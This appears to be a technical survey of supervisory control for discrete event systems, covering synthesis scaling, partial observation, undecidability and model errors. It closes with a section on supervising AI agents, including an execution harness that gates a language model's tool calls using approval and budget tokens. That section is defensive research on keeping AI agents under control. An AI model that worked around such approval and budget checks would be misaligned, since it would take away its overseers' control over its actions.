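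Even a single shared event, such as the tick of a common clock, can make a system hard to handle. Suppose ten components have cycles of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 and 29 ticks. They have 129 states in total, but they all return to their starting states together only once every 6,469,693,230 ticks. Masopust uses such prime-length cycles to encode the variables of a logical formula.

These are worst-case results. Masopust also cites work by Malik in which simple programs on standard computers handled several practical systems of 100 million states.

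### Why dividing the work is not free

In *modular synthesis*, the designer computes a separate supervisor for each requirement and runs them all at once. An event can occur only if every supervisor allows it. Each supervisor has less to do than a single supervisor enforcing all the requirements, but together they can block, as in the earlier example with the east and west doors.

Suppose a plant produces *a* and then either *c* or *d*, and its marked strings are *ac* and *ad*. One supervisor enforces a requirement that rules out *d*, so it allows only *c* after *a*. Another enforces a requirement that rules out *c*, so it allows only *d*. The plant can always finish under either supervisor alone, but it deadlocks after *a* when both are active.

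The two marked languages are K₁ = {ac} and K₂ = {ad}. In symbols, the earlier condition for two languages to be nonconflicting is

pfx(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pfx(K₁) ∩ pfx(K₂).

Here K₁ and K₂ conflict because they share the prefixes ε and a, while K₁ ∩ K₂ is empty and so has no prefixes. If the languages do not conflict, the supervisors acting together are nonblocking and as permissive as a single supervisor for all the requirements.

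If they do conflict, the designer can try to add a *coordinator*, another supervisor that keeps the plant away from the conflict. No coordinator can help in the example, because no way of finishing satisfies both requirements. If *a* were controllable and the initial state were also marked, a coordinator could avoid the conflict by forbidding *a*.

Supervisors cannot conflict if each one's marked language contains every prefix of its strings. But then every string the closed loop can produce is marked, so the nonblocking requirement is trivial.

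In general, testing for conflict means checking whether several nonblocking automata are nonblocking together, which is Masopust's problem. The obvious test combines all the supervisors, which brings back the state explosion the designer was trying to avoid. In *Supervisor Synthesis based on Abstractions of Nondeterministic Automata*, Su, van Schuppen and Rooda describe the computation such tests require as usually prohibitive.

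Testing whether separate supervisors conflict can be harder than synthesizing them. *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using a model of the Eerste Heinenoord Tunnel, a road tunnel south of Rotterdam. A program computed the set of supervisors in 220 seconds on average, but two programs that test for conflict both ran out of memory at 4 gigabytes.

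### Dividing the plant into a tree

The separate supervisors for the tunnel came from *multilevel synthesis*, which divides the plant as well as the requirements. It arranges the components in a tree of groups, according to how many requirements connect them, and computes a supervisor for each group. For example, if ten components with ten states each form five pairs, and every requirement concerns only one pair, five supervisors with at most 100 states each can replace a single supervisor with up to 10¹⁰ states.

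Components that interact with many others, known as buses, make good groups hard to find because they pull everything into one large group. Earlier work separated buses only at the top of the tree. Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues (2025), in *Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses*, also look for them inside each group. In one example, a two-armed robot moves objects to a press from a rotary table that can be raised and lowered. The supervisors have 18,118 states in total if the method does not treat buses separately, 125,880 if it separates a bus only at the top, and 5,089 if it also does so further down.

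The main test was a production line that Festo sells for training. It has six stations, 28 actuators and 59 sensors, and behaves like a factory line without making anything. A single supervisor for this line has 2.2 × 10²⁵ states. Multilevel synthesis had already replaced it by 24 supervisors with a total of 50,638 states, and the new method reduces the total to 7,393 states across 50 supervisors. Each supervisor is nonblocking for its own group, but the designer still has to check the whole system for conflicts.

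### Simplifying the plant

An *abstraction* reduces a plant by leaving out events that the supervisor does not need, such as the internal steps of one machine. This may also hide blocking. Suppose a machine calibrates itself after the event *load*. If *calibrated* follows, *process* can occur and leads to a marked state. If *jam* follows, no further event can occur. Erasing *calibrated* and *jam* from every string leaves only load·process and its prefixes, so the simplified machine appears nonblocking.

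The abstraction by Su and colleagues keeps the two outcomes of *load* separate. In the simplified machine, *load* leads either to a state where *process* is possible or to a new state that the machine cannot leave. A nonblocking supervisor must therefore forbid *load*, as it must for the original machine.

Su and colleagues prove that a supervisor that is nonblocking for the abstraction is also nonblocking for the original plant. The converse holds if, wherever one of the remaining events is possible, the plant is not in a marked state and cannot reach one through omitted events alone. Without this condition, the method may reject a supervisor that would work.

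For a plant with many components, the program adds one component at a time and simplifies the result into an abstraction before adding the next, so it never builds the full combination. However, the supervisor can observe and forbid only the events that the abstraction keeps, so it may be more restrictive than necessary. The abstraction also may not be much smaller than the original, and in the worst case it has one more state.

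### Combining a few components at a time

*Compositional synthesis* solves part of the control problem at each step. The program combines a few components, removes states that no suitable supervisor could allow, simplifies what is left, and returns the result to the remaining components. It treats uncontrollable events shared with the remaining components as controllable, because those components may prevent them. Sahar Mohajerani, Robi Malik and Martin Fabian published a version for nonblocking supervisors in 2014. Its simplification does not change the final result, so the closed loop is still maximally permissive.

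Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025), in *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, extended the method to a different kind of goal, that some events keep happening forever as long as certain others do. They compared it with a *monolithic* method, one that builds the full combination first. Each test had 8 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes. Some of the results were:

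| Problem | Tests | Solved by the monolithic method | Solved by the compositional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agency | 81 | 50 | 71 |
| Robot search mission | 81 | 17 | 29 |
| Dining philosophers | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Cat and mouse | 81 | 20 | 21 |
| Transfer line | 81 | 30 | 29 |
| Air traffic, where a solution exists | 45 | 35 | 20 |

In four of the ten problem families, the compositional method solved plants about 1,000 times larger than the monolithic method could. Doubling the monolithic method's memory to 16 gigabytes helped far less, increasing the number of problems it solved by less than 5%.

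Much of the difference seems to come from the order in which the program combines the components. The dining philosophers sit around a table and share a fork with each neighbour. If the program adds them in seating order, some events become internal at each step and can be simplified away. In the air-traffic problem, the program first combined monitors for different heights, which hardly interact, so the number of states grew almost as fast as it could. Gagliardi and colleagues expect a better order to help.

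Nonblocking supervisors present the same risk. Compositional synthesis ran out of memory when Goorden and colleagues tried it on the full tunnel model.

### Storing many states as one condition

A program can process many states together instead of listing them one by one. In a system of ten components with ten states each, the condition "component 3 is idle" describes a billion states. *Binary decision diagrams* store such conditions compactly and let the program run the standard algorithm's searches on whole sets of states. Chuan Ma and Wonham's *state tree structures* combine these diagrams with a hierarchical description of the plant. According to Su and colleagues, this method can handle a system with 10²⁴ states.

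Symbolic methods like these still compute the maximally permissive supervisor. Their memory use depends on how compactly the conditions can describe the sets, which is hard to predict from the number of states. Goorden and colleagues computed a single supervisor for the Festo line, which has 5.9 × 10²⁶ states before control, in 370 seconds. The same tools could not compute one for the tunnel, which has 1.87 × 10²²⁶.

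### Models that need no synthesis

In some models, the requirements already form a nonblocking supervisor, so the designer can skip synthesis. Goorden and colleagues give a set of rules, called CNMS, that guarantee this:

- The components share no events. Each has at least one marked state and can get from any of its states to any other.
- Every requirement has the form "this event needs this condition". The event is controllable, and no other requirement restricts it.
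- The condition is a list of alternatives. Each alternative refers to any component at most once, so it cannot contradict itself. A condition also may not exclude the only state of a component.
- The condition refers only to *sensors*, components whose events are all uncontrollable.

For example, a requirement for a movable bridge may allow *raise deck* only when the barrier sensor shows "closed". This restricts only a controllable event, so the supervisor never has to forbid an uncontrollable one. It also cannot cause blocking, because the deck has a path to a marked state and the sensors can reach whatever states the events on that path require.

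Many models break the last rule because their conditions also refer to motors, timers or other components with controllable events. Goorden and colleagues therefore draw a graph with an arrow from each restricted component to every component its conditions mention. If the graph has no cycles, the requirements are still enough. The proof can go component by component, starting with those that depend on no others.

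Cycles can cause blocking. Suppose a pump may start only when a valve is open, and the valve may open only when the pump is running. If the pump is initially off and the valve closed, and only the running and open states are marked, neither can ever change state. When there are cycles, the designer has to run synthesis, but only for the components on cycles and those that depend on them. Overlapping groups must be merged, after which no conflict test is needed.

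The Festo model has 75 components and 214 requirements, and its graph has five separate groups of components on cycles. Synthesis for each group took less than a second, and the largest of the five supervisors has 76 states. For the tunnel, the method reduced the model from 492 components to 157 and from 1,668 requirements to 1,312. The reduced model still has 1.48 × 10⁸⁷ states, but a program computed a single supervisor for it in 19.4 seconds.

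The guarantee relies on sensors changing state independently of everything else in the model. In a real bridge, the barrier sensor shows "closed" only if a motor has closed the barrier. If a requirement stops the motor from closing it, the real bridge may get stuck even though the model is nonblocking. Goorden and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A designer can model the connection between motor and sensor with shared events, but then has to treat the two as one component, which breaks the rule about sensors and may create cycles.

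### Settling for any nonblocking supervisor

A designer who does not need a maximally permissive supervisor can use methods that search for any suitable one. *Technical Report: Directed Controller Synthesis of Discrete Event Systems* (2016) describes such a search, guided by a heuristic. In its largest test, the plant had 8.9 × 10²⁷³⁴ states, and the program found a controller with 2,503 states in 1,728 seconds. Such a small controller can leave out useful behavior. For a transfer line, a row of machines connected by buffers, the search found a controller that handles only one piece at a time, so a factory using it would lose much of its output.

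Dropping maximal permissiveness also makes it possible to use tools from other fields. Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues, in *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, compared six programs:

- MTSA and Supremica come from supervisory control.
- MBP and Slugs come from *reactive synthesis*, which computes programs from requirements in temporal logic.
- MyND and PRP come from *automated planning*, a branch of AI that searches for actions leading to a goal.

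The benchmark had six problems, including a transfer line, the dining philosophers and air traffic. Each came in 36 sizes, which made 216 tests per program. The largest had about 10¹⁰ reachable states. Translating the problems for the other tools took seconds.

The planning tools did very well, and the tools made for supervisory control did not perform best. The reactive-synthesis tools solved about as many problems as the supervisory-control tools but took longer. About 55% of all runs finished within 10 minutes and another 15% within 30 minutes, while the rest reached the time limit. Ciolek and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair, because MTSA and Supremica often compute maximally permissive supervisors even when the user hasn't asked for one.

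Gagliardi and colleagues also tested their compositional method with two newer reactive-synthesis tools, Strix and Spectra, but it did not increase the number of problems either tool solved. The monolithic method took over 50% longer than the compositional one with Strix, but the monolithic method was about 20% faster with Spectra.

*Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control* (Ramezani, Krook and colleagues, 2019) compares modelling rather than speed. One of its two examples is a self-driving car that shares a circular two-lane road with another car. In TuLiP, a reactive-synthesis tool, the controller left the car parked until the designers added a requirement that it keep driving. In Supremica, a supervisory-control tool, they marked the car's starting position, so the car could always drive back there but never had to.

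The example also shows that a result can be too large for people to check before it is too large for a computer. Ramezani and colleagues found the controllers hard to interpret fully by hand even after reducing the road to one lane with five positions. They call this a major obstacle to using either approach.

### Use in industry

Much of the work on large models has come from Eindhoven University of Technology and Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways. For one waterway lock, engineers built a model with 6.0 × 10³² states and 234 requirements. A program translated the supervisor into about 12,000 lines of code for a programmable logic controller, and the engineers ran that code in an experimental set-up.

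*Modeling for supervisor synthesis* (Reijnen, Goorden and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger case, the Algera complex, which combines a lock with a movable bridge. Its supervisor controls 80 actuators, reads 96 sensors and responds to 63 operator commands. *Synthesized fault-tolerant supervisory controllers, with an application to a rotating bridge* reports on a bridge controller that engineers synthesized, implemented and tested. Companies have also used the method to develop control software for MRI scanners, metal 3D printers and the machines that make computer chips.

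The sizes of these models are little evidence of how well synthesis copes with difficult blocking problems. According to Goorden and colleagues, the supervisors for the lock, the Festo line and the Algera complex added no restrictions beyond the engineers' requirements. The synthesis was still useful because it confirmed that those requirements could not cause blocking. But the components in such infrastructure are only loosely connected, and Goorden and colleagues note that some well-known models, including one of a chip-making machine, are hard to fit into their rules.

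Industrial use is still uncommon, and researchers give different reasons. Fabian and Hellgren blamed the gap between an abstract supervisor and a working program. The work on the rotating bridge cites algorithms that until recently could not handle models of industrial size. Fokkink, Goorden and colleagues agree that recent improvements have made the method much more widely applicable. Reijnen and colleagues add that few control engineers know how to describe a plant with automata, and that clear guidelines have been lacking.

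## What if the supervisor sees only part of the plant, or the model is wrong?

The existence theorem and the algorithm assume that the supervisor observes every event and that the plant behaves exactly as the model describes. If the supervisor cannot observe some events, there may be no single least restrictive supervisor. If the model omits a transition that the real plant can make, a supervisor that is nonblocking in the model can let the plant get stuck.

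### Events that leave no trace

Under *partial observation*, the supervisor sees only some events. The *projection* P erases the unobservable events from a string. If P(s) = P(s′), the supervisor cannot tell the histories s and s′ apart, so it must allow the same events after both.

A single unobservable event can make all useful work impossible. In one version of the database migration, a backup may expire and the team can renew it. A supervisor that observes every event allows *start* while the backup is valid and forbids it after the backup expires. If nothing reports the expiry, the supervisor can't distinguish Backed-up from Backup-expired after *backup*, so it has to forbid *start* in both. Renewing the backup doesn't help, because the new one may also expire unnoticed. Without *start* there is no way back to Home, so the supervisor has to forbid *backup* as well, and the team can never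 migrate the database.

A language K is *observable* if histories that look the same to the supervisor never require different decisions. Suppose that s and s′ in pfx(K) look the same, and that the plant can produce the controllable event σ after s. If sσ is not in pfx(K), then s′σ must not be in pfx(K) either. In the migration, the closed loop under full observation fails this test because it contains backup·start but not backup·expire·start, even though backup and backup·expire look the same.

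Under partial observation, the existence theorem also requires observability. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) recounts that a nonblocking supervisor can then achieve K exactly when K is both controllable and observable. K must still be closed relative to L_m(G).

### Why the least restrictive supervisor disappears

Suppose a battery has enough charge to run pump A once or pump B once. If both run, the battery is flat and no further event can occur. Every state is marked except the one with the flat battery. The supervisor can forbid either pump from running, but it does not observe when either one runs.

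With full observation, the supervisor would let either pump run and then forbid the other. Without it, the supervisor has to give one instruction for the whole run. It can allow only A, allow only B, or forbid both, and all three supervisors are nonblocking. But a supervisor that allows everything the first two allow would let both pumps run, which makes it unsuitable. So there is no least restrictive supervisor.

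The earlier proof about combining supervisors fails at one step. The proof first changed each supervisor to forbid all controllable events after any history that its own closed loop cannot produce. The supervisor that allows only A would therefore have to forbid A after B has run, but it cannot, because that history looks the same as the start, where it allows A. The languages {ε, A} and {ε, B} are both observable, but their union is not, because it allows B after ε but not after A, which looks the same.

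### Normality, and choosing among maximal solutions

One response is to require a stricter property that does survive unions. K is *normal* if

pfx(K) = P⁻¹(P(pfx(K))) ∩ L(G),

where P⁻¹ gives all strings with a given projection. If K allows a history, it must then also allow every history of the plant that looks the same. Because unions of normal languages are normal, there is always a largest controllable and normal language within the specification.

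The drawback is that a supervisor for a normal language cannot forbid an unobservable event. If s is in pfx(K) and an unobservable event u can follow it, su looks the same as s to the supervisor, so normality requires su to be in pfx(K) too. For the two pumps, any nonempty normal language would have to let both run, so the method finds no supervisor although three exist.

When every controllable event is observable, any K that is controllable and observable is also normal, as Yin and Lafortune note in *On Maximal Permissiveness in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*. Requiring normality then makes the supervisor no more restrictive. The proof compares a history in pfx(K) with a second history that looks the same, and checks each event of the second in turn. An uncontrollable event cannot lead out of pfx(K), because K is controllable. A controllable event is observable, so it also occurs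 in the first history, after a beginning that looks the same, and observability requires K to allow it in both. The second history is therefore in pfx(K), and K is normal. In the migration with the unnoticed expiry, every controllable event is observable, so there is still a unique best supervisor.

*Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* introduces a condition stronger than observability and weaker than normality. It compares histories in K with histories in a larger reference language that look the same to the supervisor. A reasonable choice of reference language is the best closed-loop behavior under full observation. Any union of languages that satisfy the condition also satisfies it, and the supervisor can forbid events it cannot observe.

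Another response is to accept that there are several *maximal* supervisors, meaning that no other suitable supervisor allows strictly more than any of them. For the pumps, allowing only A and allowing only B are both maximal. Yin and Lafortune's *A General Approach for Synthesis of Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* collects all safe supervisors in one structure, the All Inclusive Controller. This structure alternates between the supervisor's choice of which events to allow and the next observable event, and at each point it records the set of states the plant might be in. A plant with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, so the structure can become very large. *Synthesis of Maximally Permissive Supervisors for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* extends the approach to supervisors that must also be nonblocking.

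The earlier algorithms were greedy, allowing as much as possible after each observation. Yin and Lafortune object that allowing less now may permit more later, and that a greedy result may leave out something the designer needs. A supervisor that allows only pump A is still maximal, even if pump A only rinses a pipe and pump B starts a whole day's production. *On the Maximally-Permissive Range Control Problem in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems* therefore lets the designer specify behaviour that the closed loop must include. Its methods for enlarging a given supervisor until it is maximal cover safety but not the nonblocking requirement.

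### Several supervisors with different views

A large plant may have several supervisors, each of which observes some events and controls some. In the most common arrangement, an event can occur only if every supervisor that controls it allows it. K is then *coobservable* if, whenever an event must not occur, at least one supervisor that controls it has enough information to forbid it. According to Schmidt's lecture notes, *Advanced Topics in Supervisory Control for Discrete Event Systems*, nonblocking local supervisors can achieve exactly K if and only if K is controllable, coobservable and closed relative to L_m(G). For a fixed number of supervisors, a program can check coobservability in polynomial time.

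If K fails the test, the designer will want to know whether local supervisors can achieve part of K. With a single supervisor and full observation, the designer can find this out from E↑. With several supervisors that each see only part of the plant, the question can be *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Tripakis (2001) first proved such a result for observation alone in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*. Two observers each record the events they can see, then send their complete records to a central point. The problem is to decide whether the two records always determine if the plant's string was in K. An algorithm can decide this for one observer, but no algorithm can for two or more.

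The observers may need unbounded memory, as an example from Tripakis's *Decentralized Observation Problems* shows. A plant alternates between events a and b any number of times and may then add extra b's. K contains the strings without extra b's. One observer sees only a and the other sees only b, so to tell whether a string is in K, the central point has to compare two counts that can grow without limit.

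Tripakis used the observation result to prove that a control problem is also undecidable. The supervisors in that problem do not exchange messages, but in some plants they can pass information to each other by enabling and disabling events.

The nonblocking requirement can make decentralized control undecidable. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (Komenda and Masopust, 2015) considers local supervisors that must keep the plant within a specification but need not achieve all of it. An algorithm can decide whether such supervisors exist if they are allowed to block, but no algorithm can do so if the closed loop must be nonblocking. Thistle's *Undecidability in decentralized supervision* (2005) concerns this nonblocking problem.

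Whether the supervisors can achieve exactly K can also be undecidable if their local decisions are combined differently. Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, showed this when the designer may choose any rule for combining them. Yin (2026), in *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, showed it even for a very simple rule, in which two supervisors each send one bit and the event may occur exactly when the bits differ.

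Yin's proof starts from an undecidable problem in which a list of rules gives the sequences of letters that may replace each other, and the question is whether one given word can be turned into another. Yin builds a plant that spells out one word to each of two supervisors. Each supervisor sends a bit, and the event being controlled is possible only when the bits differ. If the two words are the same, or differ by one permitted replacement, the event must not occur, so the bits must be equal. Each word therefore has one bit, which no replacement can change. When the supervisors see the two words from the original problem, the event must be possible, so the bits must differ. Suitable supervisors therefore exist exactly when the rules cannot turn one word into the other. The proof does not work under the usual arrangement, where one supervisor's objection is enough to forbid an event.

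Designers can still use methods that always finish, but these must sometimes miss a nonblocking supervisor that exists, because no algorithm can always decide whether one exists. *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2016) computes the largest solution under a condition stricter than coobservability. Komenda and Masopust instead let supervisors send one another information about events until each has enough.

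### One missing transition

Even a supervisor that observes every event can fail if its model is wrong. Suppose the team's model of the migration omits the uncontrollable event of a stored backup turning out to be corrupt, which leads from Failed-with-backup to Failed-without-backup. The supervisor computed from this model allows *backup* and then *start*. If the migration fails and the backup is corrupt, the database is lost, even though the supervisor allowed each event or could not forbid it.

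With the missing transition, *corrupt*, in the model, the algorithm deletes Failed-with-backup and then Migrating-safe, because uncontrollable events lead from each towards a dead end. The states before the migration then lose their paths to Home, so the algorithm deletes them too. Only Home remains, so the correct supervisor forbids the team to begin.

A model can also contain a transition that the real plant lacks. This cannot violate a safety requirement, because the plant does less than the model predicts, but it can cause blocking, for instance if *restore* does not work. A cautious engineer can therefore protect safety by adding every transition that might occur. But this can make the model nonblocking when the real plant is not, because an added transition may be the only route back.

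### Planning for several possible plants

*Robust* supervisory control replaces the single model with a finite list of possible plants. The supervisor must keep each plant nonblocking and within its specification. Merging the plants into one model is not enough, since a state might have a route to a marked state in one plant but not in another.

*Limited Lookahead Policies for Robust Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Boroomand, 2013) illustrates this with a simplified version of the Cassini spacecraft's propulsion system. Valves connect a fuel tank to two engines, which must never fire at the same time. Either of two valves may stick closed. If at most one fails, there are three possible plants, one without a failure and one for each stuck valve. The goals can also differ. Before a failure, the spacecraft must be able to fire an engine and switch to the other. Afterwards, it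 only needs to be able to generate thrust.

In the migration example, the list could include one plant with reliable backups and another whose backups may be corrupt. A supervisor suitable for both must forbid the migration unless the team can test which plant it has. The guarantee does not cover failures that nobody put on the list.

If many failures are possible, the supervisor may be too large to compute or store in advance. *Limited lookahead* supervision computes only the next decision. After each event, the program builds a tree of all possible sequences of the next N events and applies the standard method to it.

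The program then needs a rule for strings that reach the edge of the tree. Boroomand uses a conservative policy, which can make the supervisor more restrictive than necessary. In the original migration, suppose the program looks three events ahead and treats every string that reaches the edge as unacceptable. The string backup·start·fail reaches the edge one event before *restore* would bring the system home, so the supervisor forbids *backup*. A longer window solves this. In some systems, however, no fixed window based on strings alone is long enough to give the least restrictive result, so Boroomand also uses information about states.

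### Delayed and lost messages

A supervisor that communicates with the plant over a network may learn of an event too late. *Networked Supervisory Control Synthesis of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Rashidinejad, Reniers and Fabian, 2021) gives an example in which the supervisor should allow an event *a* at first but forbid it after an uncontrollable event *u*, because the plant would otherwise block. Until the message about *u* arrives, *u* is in effect unobservable, so the supervisor still allows *a*.

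According to Rashidinejad and colleagues, Balemi showed that the ordinary supervisor still works despite delays if no uncontrollable event ever makes an earlier command invalid. For other plants, they build a larger model that includes the messages in transit. Its clock event, *tick*, marks one unit of time. Commands and observations each take a fixed number of ticks, and observations may arrive out of order. Synthesis on this model gives a maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor under which time can always advance. They report that no earlier method for delays measured in time guaranteed both nonblocking and maximal permissiveness.

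The method assumes that messages arrive after a constant delay. Feng Lin's work on networks that also lose messages instead gives conditions that a specification must meet. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that if the specification doesn't meet them, the synthesis produces no supervisor. Longer delays also reduce what supervisors can achieve. Tripakis (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Discrete-Event Systems with Bounded or Unbounded Delay Communication*, allows at most k events while a message is in transit, and shows that different delay limits give a strict, infinite hierarchy of control problems.

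### How many wrong transitions can a supervisor tolerate?

An engineer can also check which modelling errors a finished supervisor tolerates, instead of designing one for a list of plants. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (Shih, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines a *deviation* as a set of transitions added to the plant. The supervisor tolerates a deviation if the closed loop still meets its safety requirement.

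Even a tiny plant has too many deviations to check. The paper's first example is a machine that feeds a buffer with room for one part. With six states and three events, 6 × 3 × 6 = 108 transitions are possible. The model contains seven of them, and any set of the other 101 counts as a deviation, which gives 2¹⁰¹ deviations. Most make no physical sense. In some, for example, the machine produces a part without having received one.

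Shih and colleagues therefore use a language model to select plausible transitions. They give it the automata, the meaning of each state and event, the safety requirement and the relevant physical laws, and ask for all deviations that represent realistic component faults. A conventional program then tests every combination of the listed transitions and keeps the largest combinations that the supervisor tolerates. They ran the procedure with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and checked by hand which listed transitions were physically feasible.

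| | Machine and buffer | Therac-25 | Alternating bit protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable transitions | 108 | 64 | 2,048 |
| Listed by GPT | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| Of these, feasible | 16 (89%) | 6 (67%) | 10 (63%) |
| Listed by Claude | 26 | 21 | 168 |
| Of these, feasible | 14 (54%) | 8 (38%) | 60 (36%) |
| Feasible and on both lists | 13 | 5 | 5 |

With GPT's list, the supervisor of the machine and buffer tolerates 15 of the 18 transitions together. It does not tolerate a failed unloading, in which *out* occurs but the part stays in the buffer. The supervisor then lets a new part in, and the buffer overflows.

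Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave some patients fatal overdoses. Its supervisor tolerates seven of the nine transitions, including repeated presses of the Enter key. It does not tolerate an operator selecting the electron beam by mistake and then choosing again, which matches the fault behind the real accidents. The third case, the alternating bit protocol, sends messages over unreliable channels. The analysis found that it tolerates lost, duplicated and corrupted messages, which it was designed to handle.

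The weak point is the language model's list. For the protocol, Claude found 60 feasible transitions and GPT found 10, but only five were on both lists. GPT missed at least 55 feasible faults, so the result from its list doesn't cover them. Claude's longer lists produced too many combinations to check within 24 hours. A list of 26 transitions has about 67 million, and the program did not finish in that time for either the machine or the protocol.

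The analysis covers only safety. If a supervisor keeps the plant safe with a set of added transitions, it also does so when only some of them are present, so the program needs to report only the largest tolerated sets. This does not hold for the nonblocking property, because an added transition that leads to a dead end may be harmless if a second one leads out again, but without the second the plant can block. To cover nonblocking, the program would have to test for blocking, report smaller tolerated sets too, and consider transitions that are in the model but not in the plant.

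## Has a nonblocking supervisor been built for an AI agent?

Gu and Zhu computed a nonblocking supervisor for an agent that releases software, using a 32-state model. They tested the program around the supervisor with a script in place of a language model. The underlying theory is older and covers agents that follow an ordinary program. Other tools check the actions of real language models, but they apply hand-written rules and do not compute a supervisor.

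### Agents that follow a program

*On Supervising Agents in Situation-Determined ConGolog* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Muise, 2012) extended supervisory control to agents that follow a program in the language ConGolog. The program can leave choices open, such as which object to pick up or how often to repeat an action, so it describes many possible runs. This program takes the place of the plant, and a second program describes the acceptable runs. A run is complete if the program may stop at the end of it, so complete runs serve as the marked strings.

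In one example, an agent repeatedly picks up an object, uses it any number of times and discards it. If the object breaks, which the supervisor cannot prevent, the agent must repair it. The supervisor must ensure that no object breaks twice. The maximally permissive supervisor therefore forbids the agent to use an object after repairing it, so the agent can only discard it. The example resembles the earlier machine that may break down only once, but the supply of objects is infinite, so a finite automaton cannot describe the system.

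De Giacomo and colleagues prove that exactly one maximally permissive supervisor always exists. In some cases that supervisor allows no runs, and Ramadge and Wonham would then say that no supervisor exists.

An infinite set of runs may have no finite description, so a computer cannot always work out the supervisor in advance. The 2012 method instead makes each decision while the agent is running. Before allowing a controllable action, it checks whether uncontrollable actions that follow could break the specification.

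This check can still lead the agent into a dead end. Suppose the agent can either finish at once or *prepare* and then *commit*, and a forbidden uncontrollable event may follow *commit*. The check allows *prepare*, since no uncontrollable event can happen right after it, but then forbids *commit*, which leaves the agent stuck. To avoid this, the method must also search ahead for a complete run. It finds none that begins with *prepare*, so it forbids *prepare* too.

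In *Online Agent Supervision in the Situation Calculus*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance consider agents that learn about their surroundings as they act. A travel-planning agent, for instance, may find out whether a flight has seats only by asking the airline. Suppose a forbidden uncontrollable event may follow one of two actions, and the agent does not know which. The 2012 theory gives a different supervisor for each possibility, and each allows the harmless action. A supervisor that has to rely on what the agent knows must forbid both actions. Banihashemi and colleagues prove that a unique maximally permissive supervisor again exists and is nonblocking.

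A supervisor can also restrict an agent that learns by trial and error. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) describes supervisors that enforce required behaviour without changing which behaviour is best for the agent. The designer can use its method to check this property in advance only if they have a model of the agent's environment.

### A supervisor between a language model and its tools

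Nobody can write down a language model's behaviour as a short program. Gu and Zhu avoid this difficulty by modelling the task instead of the agent. Their Petri net records which steps have happened, which approvals are unused and how much of the budget is left. The language model proposes a tool call, and a program called the execution harness puts the proposal through four checks:

1. An interface must be able to match the proposal to an event in the net.
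2. A validator must accept the content of the call, for instance by comparing it with a list of permitted values.
3. The net must contain the tokens that the event needs.
4. The supervisor must allow the event.

If the proposal passes all four, the harness makes the call and updates the net. Otherwise, the language model receives an error and may propose something else, or the same thing again.

The agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes are controllable events because the harness can refuse them. Tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents are uncontrollable, and the harness records them in the net when they occur.

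The net represents approvals and budgets as tokens, which are unrelated to the text tokens that language models process. Each time a reviewer approves a deployment, the net gains a token, and each deployment removes one. The number of deployments can therefore never exceed the number of approvals. This follows from the structure of the net, without any search through its states. An "approved" flag would not be enough, because the agent could deploy ten times on one approval. A finite automaton could count unused approvals, like parts in an unlimited buffer, only up to a limit.

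The designer decides for each condition whether an event uses it up or only tests it. Starting a rollout, for example, uses up an approval but only tests that no release freeze is in force. A token can also carry a fingerprint of the file the reviewer approved, which stops the agent from using the approval for a different file.

Tokens alone do not prevent blocking. An agent with a budget of ten calls cannot make an eleventh, but it may use the tenth before it has finished and then be stuck. Gu and Zhu therefore also compute a supervisor by applying the standard algorithm to the net's states, which must be finite in number. The forbidden states are the hazards. The marked states are those where the run is over because the agent has completed the task, given up or handed it to a human. They compute the supervisor beforehand, so during a run the harness only looks up which events it allows.

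### The release agent

In the main example, an agent plans a software patch, runs tests and a security scan in either order, and asks a human to review the result. After approval, it can start a rollout. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and the only forbidden outcome is a release going live during a freeze. A run ends when the release is live, the patch fails its checks or its review, or the agent aborts a rollout because of a freeze.

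Gu and Zhu computed the supervisor for five versions of this process. A rollout goes live as soon as it is complete in the first four versions, but in the fifth it goes live only after a separate *publish* step.

| Version | States in the net | States kept | Reachable under the supervisor | Deployment possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase, only freeze events uncontrollable | 27 | 22 | 20 | no |
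| The same, and the agent can abort a rollout | 28 | 25 | 20 | no |
| The same, and freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| The same, and completion is uncontrollable | 30 | 24 | 20 | no |
| Separate *publish* step, completion uncontrollable | 32 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the first version, freezes never end. An incident can follow any approval and leave the agent permanently unable to use it, so the supervisor forbids the approval to avoid this dead end. Being able to abort a rollout doesn't help, because an agent with an unused approval has no rollout to abort. If freezes can end, the agent can wait and then deploy.

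These three versions assume that the supervisor can stop a rollout halfway. The deployment system actually completes a rollout without further action by the agent, so the fourth version makes completion uncontrollable. If an incident occurs during a rollout, the release goes live during the freeze. A supervisor cannot prevent the incident or the completion, so any safe supervisor, nonblocking or not, must forbid every rollout from starting.

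The fourth version still has a nonblocking supervisor, but only because the model treats approval as controllable. Without a rollout, the agent can never use an approval, so the supervisor again prevents the reviewer from giving one, which software can't do when the reviewer is human.

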